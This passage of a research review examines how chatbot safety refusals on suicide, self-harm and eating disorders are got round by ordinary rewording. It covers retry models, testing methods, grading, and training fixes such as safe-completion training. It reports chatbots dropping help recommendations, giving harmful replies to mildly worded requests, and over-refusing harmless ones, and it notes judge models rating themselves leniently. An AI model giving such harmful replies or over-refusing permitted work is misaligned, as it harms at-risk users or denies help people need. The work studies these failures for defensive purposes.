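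Differences between users, by contrast, raise the share who eventually get the answer. If half of users have a persistence rate of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the average is 0.5, but 9.6% eventually get the answer, compared with 3.9% when everyone has a rate of 0.5. Nearly 90% of those who get it are from the persistent half. Persistent users also seem to explain the odd result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Kireyev compared near-identical messages, refusals seemed to raise re-engagement by 7 points, but only by 2 when the two messages had to come from different users. If people in crisis are unusually persistent, an average over all users will understate their risk.

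Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model reads the earlier messages before it replies. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply in 99.7% of conversations. In at least half of their conversations, eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the user declined once. Across all conversations, 27% ended with the chatbot still recommending it after the user had declined ten times.

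If each reply had been independent of the ones before it, nearly all the chatbots would have continued as they began. These figures show that one short message can abruptly change a chatbot's later replies, but they cannot supply a pass rate, because dropping a recommendation is not the same as giving a harmful answer. A message could also make the model stricter. For example, a disclosure earlier in the conversation could lead it to refuse a question it would otherwise have answered. Attempts in separate conversations should be closer to independent, unless the chatbot has memory across conversations.

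Users may also learn from their attempts. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) describes a model in which people draw on some of their past attempts when making a new one. Those who draw on none make independent attempts that get no better, while those who draw on all of them improve and try again faster. An ordinary chatbot user is probably somewhere in between, and may learn one useful thing from the first refusal and then run out of ideas. The right-hand column of the table assumes this, but nobody seems to have measured it.

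A developer with enough data can let both rates vary with the attempt:

*P* = *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₁(1 − *p*₂)*c*₂*p*₃ + …

Here *p*₂ is the pass rate on the second attempt among users who reached it, and *c*₁ is the share of users who try again after the first refusal. Calculating *P* separately for different kinds of request and user before averaging avoids most of the errors above.

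### Strategic classification

The retry model takes the persistence rate as given and does not explain why anyone would change their wording. Strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, treats the change as a choice. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a classifier, which is a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant may then alter the information the classifier uses, at a cost.

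Their example is a school that has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. If the school bases admissions on the number of books, parents can buy books nobody will read.

In symbols, *x* is Contestant's true position, such as the number of books at home. The classifier *f* gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant presents whichever position *y* gives the best result after subtracting the cost of getting there:

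Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − cost(*x*, *y*)

Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes position only if it can reach an acceptable one at a cost below 2. Jury maximises the probability that the decision after any such change, *f*(Δ(*x*)), matches the correct decision for the original position, *h*(*x*).

Jury can plan for the change. Suppose the school wants only children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.04. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get a place, since 50 would cost 2, which is all the place is worth to them. If the school sets the requirement at 150, only families that already have more than 100 will meet it. The school then makes the right decision for everyone, but a family with 101 books has to buy 49 more to get a place it already deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*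 (2018) calls the average cost to people who deserved acceptance the "social burden".

This defence works because applicants who should be refused have to change more than others to be accepted. It suits spam because a spammer who removes a malicious link to get past the filter loses the point of sending the message. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam data from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

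Rewording a question to a chatbot takes nearly everyone about the same effort, usually a few seconds of typing. If a nurse, a novelist and a person in crisis can all state an acceptable purpose equally easily, a stricter rule about stated purposes will make all three type more without helping to tell them apart. Users lose more than a little time by rewording only if the milder question gets a less useful answer, as it would if the model answered a general question in general terms.

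Hardt and colleagues also assume that Contestant knows the rule exactly, which chatbot users do not. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers users who have to work out an approximate version of the rule, and argues that secrecy does not prevent gaming because it leads people to try to learn the rule. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), people misjudge which features matter, put effort into the wrong ones, and may fall short of the threshold or overshoot it. A user who wrongly thinks a refusal was about rudeness may add "please" without addressing the actual reason for it.

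Both papers describe people trying to satisfy a rule, but a user who hasn't noticed a gentle refusal isn't responding to one.

Honest clarification also fits the theory badly. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of people who have to reword inoffensive posts that a filter has wrongly censored. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) extends the theory to users who want a correct decision, whether or not it is favourable. The nurse who adds that she needs the answer for work wants the chatbot to judge her correctly, and she has given it true information that her first message lacked. In the original game, Jury would treat her addition only as manipulation to discount.

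The person in crisis is hard to model for a different reason. The theory counts acceptance as a gain for Contestant, but someone who gets the self-harm instructions they asked for may be much worse off. What they want may also change from one message to the next, and then the classifier has no fixed *h*(*x*) to match.

### How much rewording reveals about risk

If at-risk users reword refused requests more often than others, a developer might treat rewording as a warning sign. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how useful that sign would be.

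Take 10,000 people whose request a chatbot has refused, and suppose that 1% of them, or 100, are at risk. Suppose also that 60% of the at-risk users reword the request, compared with 20% of the others. That gives 60 at-risk users and 1,980 others, so the probability that someone who rewords is at risk is

60 / (60 + 1,980) ≈ 2.9%

Rewording a request after a refusal nearly triples the probability that a user is at risk, but about 97% of users flagged for rewording would not be at risk. Suicide risk scales have the same problem.

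Now suppose that the developer looks for an earlier disclosure, such as a statement in a previous message that the user has thought about suicide. If 50% of the at-risk users have made one and 1% of the others have, the calculation becomes

50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

The disclosure is much better evidence than rewording because it is 50 times as common among at-risk users as among other users, while rewording is only three times as common. If the two signs are otherwise unrelated, a user who shows both has a 60% chance of being at risk. But half of at-risk users never made a disclosure, and a chatbot can use one only if it still has access to the earlier message.

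All these figures are invented, and in reality people at risk and people not at risk could differ less in how often they reword. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44% of chat users in a creative assistant's logs reformulated their requests, mostly to change something about the result, such as a colour or a font. Those users had not been refused, so the figure isn't directly comparable. But if 44% of people not at risk reworded, a reworded request would raise the probability that a user is at risk only from 1% to about 1.4%.

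The starting probability matters as well. Among people who ask for details of a suicide method, far more than 1% may be at risk. If 20% are, the original rates of rewording raise the probability to 43%, although the subject of the question is then stronger evidence of risk than the rewording.

Several rewordings in a row are weaker evidence of risk than they would be if each were independent. Three independent rewordings, each three times as common among at-risk users, would raise the probability that a user is at risk from 1% to 21%. But someone who has reworded twice is probably persistent, or has a question the chatbot keeps misunderstanding, and either would make a third rewording likely whether or not they are at risk.

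If 2.9% of users are at risk, there are 33 who are not for every one who is. A developer's response is worth making if it helps that one person more than it harms the other 33 combined. Withholding dangerous detail could easily meet that standard, and so could a short, friendly question about what the person needs. Closing the account, accusing the user of manipulation or sending the police would not. Among users who have made an earlier disclosure, only about two are not at risk for each one who is, which can justify a more intrusive response.

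Treating rewording as suspicious in itself would also change how users behave. The nurse, for example, would learn that explaining herself makes matters worse. Like patients who hide things from doctors out of shame or fear, users who are accused may say less next time or go elsewhere, and the chatbot would lose the more informative disclosures.

When a user rewords a refused request, the model should still consider what they disclosed earlier, even if the new purpose they give is true. It should judge the new request together with all the other available information about the person, and give very little weight to the mere fact that they asked again.

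## Testing safeguards with ordinary rewording

The retry formula requires a pass rate for each attempt, which a developer can get only by testing the requests that ordinary users make. Standard sets of harmful requests are a poor substitute because, as *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found, both the sets and models' refusals depend heavily on overt cues. A model that scores well on them may therefore still fail when the wording is milder. Tests should also continue past the first request, because Schoene and Canca (2025) found that models' first refusals of questions about self-harm often did not hold later in the same conversation, according to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions*.

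### Choosing the harm and the users

A developer should test each harm separately, because a model that handles one subject well may handle a related one badly. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test. With GPT-5.2, 29% of replies about suicide and self-harm were harmful, compared with 54% of replies about eating disorders. Four of the six researchers had an interest in the result, because they work for Slingshot AI and were comparing its mental health chatbot, Ash, with OpenAI's models.

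The test should also cover several levels of danger. McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide that someone might ask a chatbot. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer would help someone harm themselves, and the researchers sorted the questions into five levels by average rating, as PsyPost describes. In October 2024 they asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, then coded the 9,000 replies as direct or indirect.

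None of the three chatbots directly answered any question at the highest risk level. At the next level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, slightly more often than for low-risk questions (73%), according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. ChatGPT would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the highest-risk questions.

The 78% comes from only five questions. Asking each one 100 times shows how consistently ChatGPT answered those five, but not how it would answer other questions of similar risk. The clinicians rated the questions rather than the replies, so the study doesn't show how much harm each direct answer could have done.

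Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on three later models. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5 gave direct answers 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. At the highest risk level, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never gave direct answers. GPT-5.1 did so 14% of the time, and nearly all of those answers were to one question, which it usually answered directly. Later models were not steadily more cautious, so a developer needs to repeat the test for each release. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and these figures may not apply to it.

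The developer also has to decide whose behaviour to test. A teenager, a person in crisis and a nurse may reword the same refused question differently, and an answer that is useful to the nurse may be dangerous to the other two. A single "vulnerable user" defined for testing would be an average that might not describe any real person.

### Collecting the words people use

Conversation logs from consenting users are the best source of natural wording, because nobody wrote them for a test. They can include wording that a researcher writing prompts would be unlikely to think of. Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and how close the user was to it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not detect the meaning, but the main model did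 and offered crisis resources.

Logs will miss rewordings sent to another chatbot, though, and people in crisis may be less willing than others to share their conversations. Clinicians can fill some of these gaps because they have heard many people describe the same problem. But patients who hide suicidal thoughts from a clinician may type them into an app, so clinicians' examples may be more guarded than what a chatbot receives.

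People who have been suicidal can suggest what they might have typed and point out wording that sounds false. They should be able to stop at any time and have support available. Their accounts have limits, because they are remembering a crisis when they are no longer in it and may be further into recovery than the users the developer is worried about. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), people with lived experience were among those who commented on the test's design, but clinicians wrote the profiles of its simulated users.

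For the most dangerous subjects, a developer can study how people reword harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Volunteers see the refusal and write what they would send next, and the developer then makes the same kinds of change to dangerous requests. This avoids asking anyone to seek dangerous information, but people may reword differently when they are frightened or desperate.

Some developers will want a language model to produce the rewordings because it is much cheaper, but the model may change the request itself. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 60 medical cases in a patient's voice, with instructions not to add or remove any fact. A doctor compared each rewrite with the original and found that eight had changed the content or made the case seem more or less urgent,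 including one that moved the story from the patient to a relative. The researchers replaced all eight. Without that check, they might have faulted a chatbot for changing its answer when the question itself had changed.

The reviewer should also remove any rewording that an untrained person would not think of on their own. Otherwise the set gradually becomes a collection of jailbreaks, and the results no longer describe ordinary users. The developer should keep the finished set private, because a list of wordings that get harmful answers could help people do harm.

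### Pairing risky requests with harmless ones

A test should pair each risky request with a harmless one in similar words, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get the best possible score. In the test by Stamatis and colleagues, Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but it also directly answered only 27% of low-risk questions and 5% of very-low-risk ones, so its caution doesn't show that it could tell high-risk questions from low-risk ones. Some of its indirect replies may have been helpful, since replying with a supportive question counted as indirect. McBain and colleagues found that Gemini also avoided direct answers whatever the risk, while ChatGPT tended not to answer even low-risk questions about where to find support.

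A pair of messages that differ in only one way can also show what a safeguard is reacting to. The clearest example is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the consumer health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote each of 30 medical cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test or examination results added. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. That gave 16 variants of each version and 960 replies in total.

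In one case, a 27-year-old had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, had thought of a method and wanted help. When the message included only this, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared with all 16 replies. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the patient's level of danger, the banner appeared with none of the 16.

They then wrote five more cases involving suicidal thoughts, bringing the total to 14 versions. The banner appeared for only four. Among the six versions in which the patient was actively suicidal and had identified a method, the banner appeared for one.

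This is strong evidence that an irrelevant detail could turn the banner off, but it doesn't show how often that happens to real users. The 16 variants were nearly identical, so the contrast between 0 and 16 comes, in effect, from a single pair of messages. Even without the banner, ChatGPT Health still responded to the danger by advising the patient to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, one of two answers that the doctors who set the standard had accepted as reasonable.

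Testers can also usefully compare a risky request with the same request with a purpose added. Stamatis and colleagues did this using the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, first without the purpose and then with it.

| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12%, then 13% | 44%, then 54% | 29%, then 23% |
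| Eating disorders | 18%, then 34% | 58%, then 83% | 54%, then 52% |
| Substance use | 31%, then 45% | 54%, then 69% | 45%, then 43% |

Adding a purpose to the prompts made GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 more likely to give harmful replies, especially about eating disorders, but had little effect on GPT-5.2 or made it slightly safer. GPT-5.2 was still far from safe, because it gave many harmful replies to the original prompts. A developer who looked only at the effect of rewording might have missed that.

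Some risky requests are worded the same as harmless ones, as when a suicidal teenager and a novelist ask the same question. The two tests then have to differ in what the user said earlier, so they need longer conversations.

### Running whole conversations

In a whole-conversation test, the user's side can be a fixed script or a language model playing a person. A script sends every chatbot the same messages, so two versions of a model are easier to compare, but its next line may not fit the chatbot's reply. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer the medical cases in ordinary prose, 37% of the replies included a question for the patient, and 60% gave advice that depended on details the patient had not yet given. They recommend writing the patient's answers in advance so that sensible questions from the chatbot can be answered.

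A simulated user can respond to whatever the chatbot writes, so it can reveal failures that nobody planned for. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested nine chatbots from five companies this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief or approval for a risky plan. A model simulated each of the resulting 30 users three times with each chatbot, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

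Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with users prone to mania or psychosis. Simulated users with no vulnerability, who wanted the same kinds of things, got replies that were much less concerning. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some became steadily worse, some went wrong almost immediately, and some recovered. A single score for the whole conversation would hide these differences, so a developer should record the turn when the first harmful reply appears.

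That turn may also be the best place to intervene. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversation. This improvement was small on a ten-point scale, but it showed no clear sign of fading.

In a rewording test, simulated users should keep asking, up to a fixed number of attempts, even if most real users would stop sooner. If they gave up as often as real users do, the developer might have too few third attempts to measure the pass rate. The developer can instead use logs to measure how often real users keep asking. The pass rates may still be somewhat wrong, because the few real users who reach a third attempt may ask for different things from those who stop.

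The developer should test both the model and the finished product. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the ChatGPT Health website, so they could see whether the crisis banner appeared. Weilnhammer and colleagues connected directly to the models, which let them compare nine under similar conditions but left out any extra safeguards in the companies' apps. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 with and without the app's system prompt showed that the difference between testing the model and testing the product can be large.

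### Grading the replies

Clinicians should grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and they need clear instructions and practice. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians use a detailed form to grade each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 doctors used a sliding scale from 1 to 10, and the correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was only 0.41. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the form and the training probably explain much of the difference.

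The form that Bentley and colleagues used covers whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person towards human help, was supportive and stayed within its role. The most serious fault in each area determines the grade, so kindness elsewhere in a conversation can't make up for a dangerous answer. One of the serious faults is asking about suicidal thoughts in a way that invites a "no", as the psychiatrists in Rose McCabe's recordings often did.

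Clinicians cannot read every conversation in a large test, so most developers will use a model to judge the rest. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, which is good enough for most comparisons. However, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models judged their own replies more leniently than other models did. The judge should therefore be a different model from the one under test, and clinicians should recheck a sample that includes conversations the judge rated safe.

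Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in the audit, 1.0, but the same model had played the users, and a related Claude model had been the judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That was still better than the runner-up's 3.0, but Weilnhammer and colleagues compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original test. Sonnet 4.5 was probably the safest of the nine chatbots, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

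A grading scale can also create failures that the replies don't contain. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health sent patients to a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 emergency replies (52%), when they needed an emergency department immediately. The prompt required it to choose one of four levels of urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same emergency cases to six other models and found that the error rate depended heavily on the format:

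- 17% when they used the original prompt
- 50% when the case was in a patient's voice and the model could answer freely
- 21% when the case was in a patient's voice but the model had to choose one letter

All the free answers that counted as errors had been scored at the 24-to-48-hour level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that these answers typically told the patient to get seen that day and explained when to go straight to an emergency department, but the scale had no level for that advice. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that its 52% was wrong, but the figure is less alarming than it first appears. It also comes from only two medical conditions, and one, an asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

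A test of rewording has the same problem if graders can choose only "answered" or "refused", because they would have to count a safe completion as one or the other. Grading harm and helpfulness separately is better. Where clinicians disagree about a reply, the developer should publish the disagreement, because it may show that the right answer is unclear.

### Reporting results by attempt and by group

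Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 conversations with at-risk users and 1,000 with users who show no sign of risk. Each conversation starts with a request the model should refuse, and the simulated user always asks three times. Graders mark each reply as harmful or as a refusal. The developer then uses logs to estimate how many real users would have reached each attempt. In this invented example, 60% of at-risk users ask again after each refusal, compared with 20% of the other group.

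| Harmful answers | Users with no sign of risk | At-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Second attempt | 10 of 198 (5%) | 89 of 594 (15%) |
| Third attempt | 2 of 38 (5%) | 61 of 303 (20%) |
| Whole conversation | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

On first attempts, the model looks safe, and equally safe for both groups. Over the whole conversation, about one in six at-risk users gets a harmful answer. At-risk users ask again more often than the other group, and their rewordings get past the safeguards more often.

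The developer could hide this result without meaning to. Counting replies instead of conversations would put the harmful-answer rate for at-risk users at 8% (160 of 1,897 replies), because each refusal before a harmful answer would count as a success. Combining the groups would hide the result even more, giving an average of 2.9% over all conversations if 5% of users who make this request are at risk.

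The harmless partners need a separate table showing the share of users who eventually get an answer. A developer could reduce the 16% to almost nothing by making the model refuse everything after a first refusal, and only this table would show how often that kept users from getting answers to harmless requests.

Small tests can miss harmful answers. If 50 conversations produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of conversations. Repeating the same few conversations does not solve this, because the repeats show only how the model handles those few. To learn about an at-risk group, a developer needs many different requests from many different people in it.

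### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The 27 doctors in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues gave the simulated users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and rated only 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw one message and reply at a time, and were asked whether they could imagine a real person writing such a message. Each message can be believable even if the set is a poor sample of what people write. The clinicians who rated whole conversations for Bentley and colleagues gave mixed ratings for realism and for how well the simulated users showed their intended level of risk.

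The simulated users in the *Nature Medicine* audit also had instructions to provoke a failure. They could not directly ask for step-by-step self-harm instructions, which made them more like ordinary users than most attackers are, but they still planned their messages to get a bad reply. The University of Oxford cautioned in its announcement that the results do not show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. An anonymous reviewer pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, which a ten-turn test cannot reproduce.

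Real conversations avoid these problems but bring others. In the 20,000 Ash conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the safety classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The three in which it had not are a minimum, because clinicians saw only conversations that an automated judge had flagged. The judge was run four times, and clinicians reviewed a September conversation if at least one run flagged it, but a December conversation only if at least three did. The stricter rule may partly explain why clinicians found no failures in December.

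That audit also measured whether users received crisis resources, not whether any of them got a harmful answer by rewording a request. To measure that, clinicians would have to read what followed each refusal, including in conversations that never mentioned suicide.

A developer can at least check simulated users against logs on behaviour that is easy to count, such as how often people ask again after a refusal, how long their messages are, and how often they add a purpose, change the subject or complain. Most conversations in Kireyev's logs stopped at the refusal, so a simulated user that always asks again is a poor guide to overall risk, even if it measures later pass rates well. The comparison will be least reliable for people in crisis, because few of their conversations are likely to be available. For them, simulated conversations are better for finding failures and comparing versions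 of a model than for estimating how many people a failure will affect.

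## Training models to respond to meaning and need

Tests can show that a milder phrasing gets a harmful answer, but the cause is usually the examples the developer used to teach the model to refuse. Developers can change those examples or what the training rewards.

### Why models learn the words instead of the harm

In the simplest kind of safety training, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model until it is likely to refuse such requests. The developer also pairs harmless requests with ordinary answers, so that the model doesn't refuse everything. The pairs don't show which part of a request made it harmful. If alarming words and real harm nearly always occur together in the examples, a model can get most of them right by relying on the words alone.

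Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful training requests contain an alarming word, and only 10 of 1,000 harmless ones do. A model that refuses only when a request contains such a word will wrongly refuse 10 harmless requests and wrongly answer 100 harmful ones. Its accuracy will be 94.5%, which may look acceptable in testing. But a real user who has just been refused may well drop the alarming word, and the model will then answer every time.

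Real models learn something subtler than a list of words, but Golchin and Wetter's finding that refusals depend heavily on overt cues suggests that the comparison is roughly fair. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Given two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and flatly refused the blunter one. A sentence or two also swayed doctors in the prescribing trials, but they could draw on the rest of the consultation.

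### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

Harmful requests also contain a lot of harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse that too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as real customers. Making a video and the phrase "Can you help me" are both harmless, but the training pairs them with a refusal.

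To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then rephrased each harmless version at three levels. The first level kept every object and action, the second could drop one, and the third could drop any number. At the third level, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet, only obtaining documents safely from an office.

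The researchers put these requests to two small open models before and after safety training. The training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

A higher α puts more weight on refusing. The table gives the share of requests refused when α was 0.2. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake.

| Harmless request | Llama 3 variant: before, then after | Llama 2: before, then after |
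|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed, rest unchanged | 4%, then 71% | 22%, then 67% |
| Level 1: same content, new words | 3%, then 71% | 17%, then 66% |
| Level 2: may drop one element | 3%, then 64% | 15%, then 62% |
| Level 3: may drop any elements | 2%, then 45% | 3%, then 32% |

As the explanation predicts, both models refused less often the further the requests moved from the harmful originals. Rewording the requests without changing their content made almost no difference, so the models had learned more than exact phrases. But Llama 2 already showed part of this pattern before the training, when it refused the closest versions most often.

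Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training examples, paired with ordinary answers. The model could no longer succeed by refusing anything that mentioned filing cabinets, because some requests about filing cabinets now had answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general instructions from a public collection called Alpaca. These are the results for the Llama 3 variant:

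| Measure | Before training | Trained with general examples | Trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests chosen to be difficult, refused | 17% | almost 100% | 59% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples did far better than a set nearly 90 times as large, but models trained on them also refused fewer harmful requests. When the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of supplying them, the model failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests with the matched examples, compared with 8% with the general ones. With looser matches, from the second and third levels, the model refused 55% and 60% of everyday requests, but failed to refuse only about 4% of harmful ones.

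A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has learned to refuse almost any request, whether or not it contains alarming words. Commercial models do not do this, so the size of these effects probably won't carry over to them.

The study mainly measured over-refusal. It also tested harmful requests, but those were openly harmful, and an automated check counted any reply without a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a failure to refuse. A good safe completion could therefore have counted as a successful attack. Xue and colleagues did not test whether the models answered mildly worded risky requests, which is the error that matters most for casual circumvention.

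### Leaving the stock refusal out of training

The replies used in training can also teach a model to rely on cues. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, treat a request *x* as the sum of two signals, its meaning and its surface pattern of words:

φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*)

Kim and Kim used the equation as a way of thinking about the problem and did not try to separate its two parts inside a model. The phrases "blow up a house" and "blow up a balloon" have almost the same surface pattern but very different meanings. Kim and Kim suspected that stock refusals lead models to rely on the surface pattern. The same apology follows hundreds of different harmful requests, whereas an explanation has to address what the person asked for.

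They trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the replies to the harmful requests between versions. Some replies gave a refusal and then a reason, some gave only the refusal, and some gave only the reason, such as that the act is illegal and dangerous. In a further version, the reason named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring only to "this kind of behavior".

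The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often they answered requests from MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful ones.

| Training reply to harmful requests | Llama 3.1: harmless answered, harmful answered | Mistral: harmless answered, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 40%, 2% | 52%, 0% |
| Refusal only | 46%, 2% | 55%, 1% |
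| Reason only | 65%, 6% | 76%, 6% |
| Reason only, naming the act | 75%, 5% | 84%, 8% |

Removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal, and naming the act reduced it further. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across the formats, but this slightly overstates Mistral's safety, since its harmful answers rose from none to 8%.

The trouble seems to come largely from repetition. When the researchers began every reason with "Thank you for asking!" instead of the refusal, Llama 3.1 still answered only 45% of the harmless requests. With 15 differently worded refusals instead of one, it answered 55%. A fixed opening, even a friendly one, probably makes it easy for the model to treat all the safety examples alike.

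In a further experiment, the researchers added a stock refusal only to the 50 or so replies where the request contained "shoot", and gave reasons alone in the rest. The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", such as those about photography, compared with 88% when no reply contained a refusal. Its answers to harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. However, the model answered fewer harmless questions containing "money" whichever word the refusal was tied to.

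Kim and Kim also looked at which word in each of 79 harmless questions most affected how Llama 3.1 began its reply. It was a risky-looking word in 48 of the questions for the model trained on refusals with reasons, and in none for the model trained on reasons alone.

This study also measured over-refusal. Its safety checks included jailbreaks, which often put a harmful request in innocent language. Llama 3.1 answered about a fifth of them, whether or not its training included the stock refusal. Those answers are closer to the opposite error, but people wrote the jailbreaks to deceive a model, and the wording may not resemble what an untrained person would type.

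Training on reasons alone might also make at-risk users feel more judged, because the reasons mostly concern illegality and harm, and some users already take a refusal as a judgement on themselves. Kim and Kim did not ask people how the replies made them feel.

Neither study tried the counterpart to matched harmless examples, which is to rewrite harmful requests in mild words and pair them with safe replies. Training on both kinds of example would pair alarming words with ordinary answers and mild words with cautious ones, so the words alone would no longer predict the right reply. The developer would need rewordings from real users, because a model's own rewrites might contain cues that people's do not.

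### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, called safe-completion training, which assesses the model's reply rather than the user's request. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training focuses on the wrong thing, because it teaches models to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones when many could be either.

To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model a request and the company's written safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and drafts a reply, and another model discards unsafe drafts. OpenAI then trains a new model to produce the same reasoning and replies without seeing the policy. The new model learns from these examples when to answer directly, when to give general help without operational detail, and when to refuse with a short reason and an alternative.

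Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes replies, and two automated graders score each one from 0 to 1, for safety (*s*) and for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can count as helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals with a clear explanation or a safer alternative. The reward is the helpfulness score (*h*) multiplied by the safety score (*s*). To use invented scores, a full answer to a risky question with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0 gets a reward of 0, a flat refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, and a general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6. Refusal training could have given the flat refusal full marks.

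A drawback of multiplying the scores is that a reply with slightly too much detail (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.7) scores 0.7, higher than the safe general answer. The grader therefore has to penalise small violations heavily wherever one extra detail could do serious harm.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the test is whether a reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. A model may, for example, describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not coach someone through a theft. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

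### What the comparison with refusal training found

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. The second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable in other ways.

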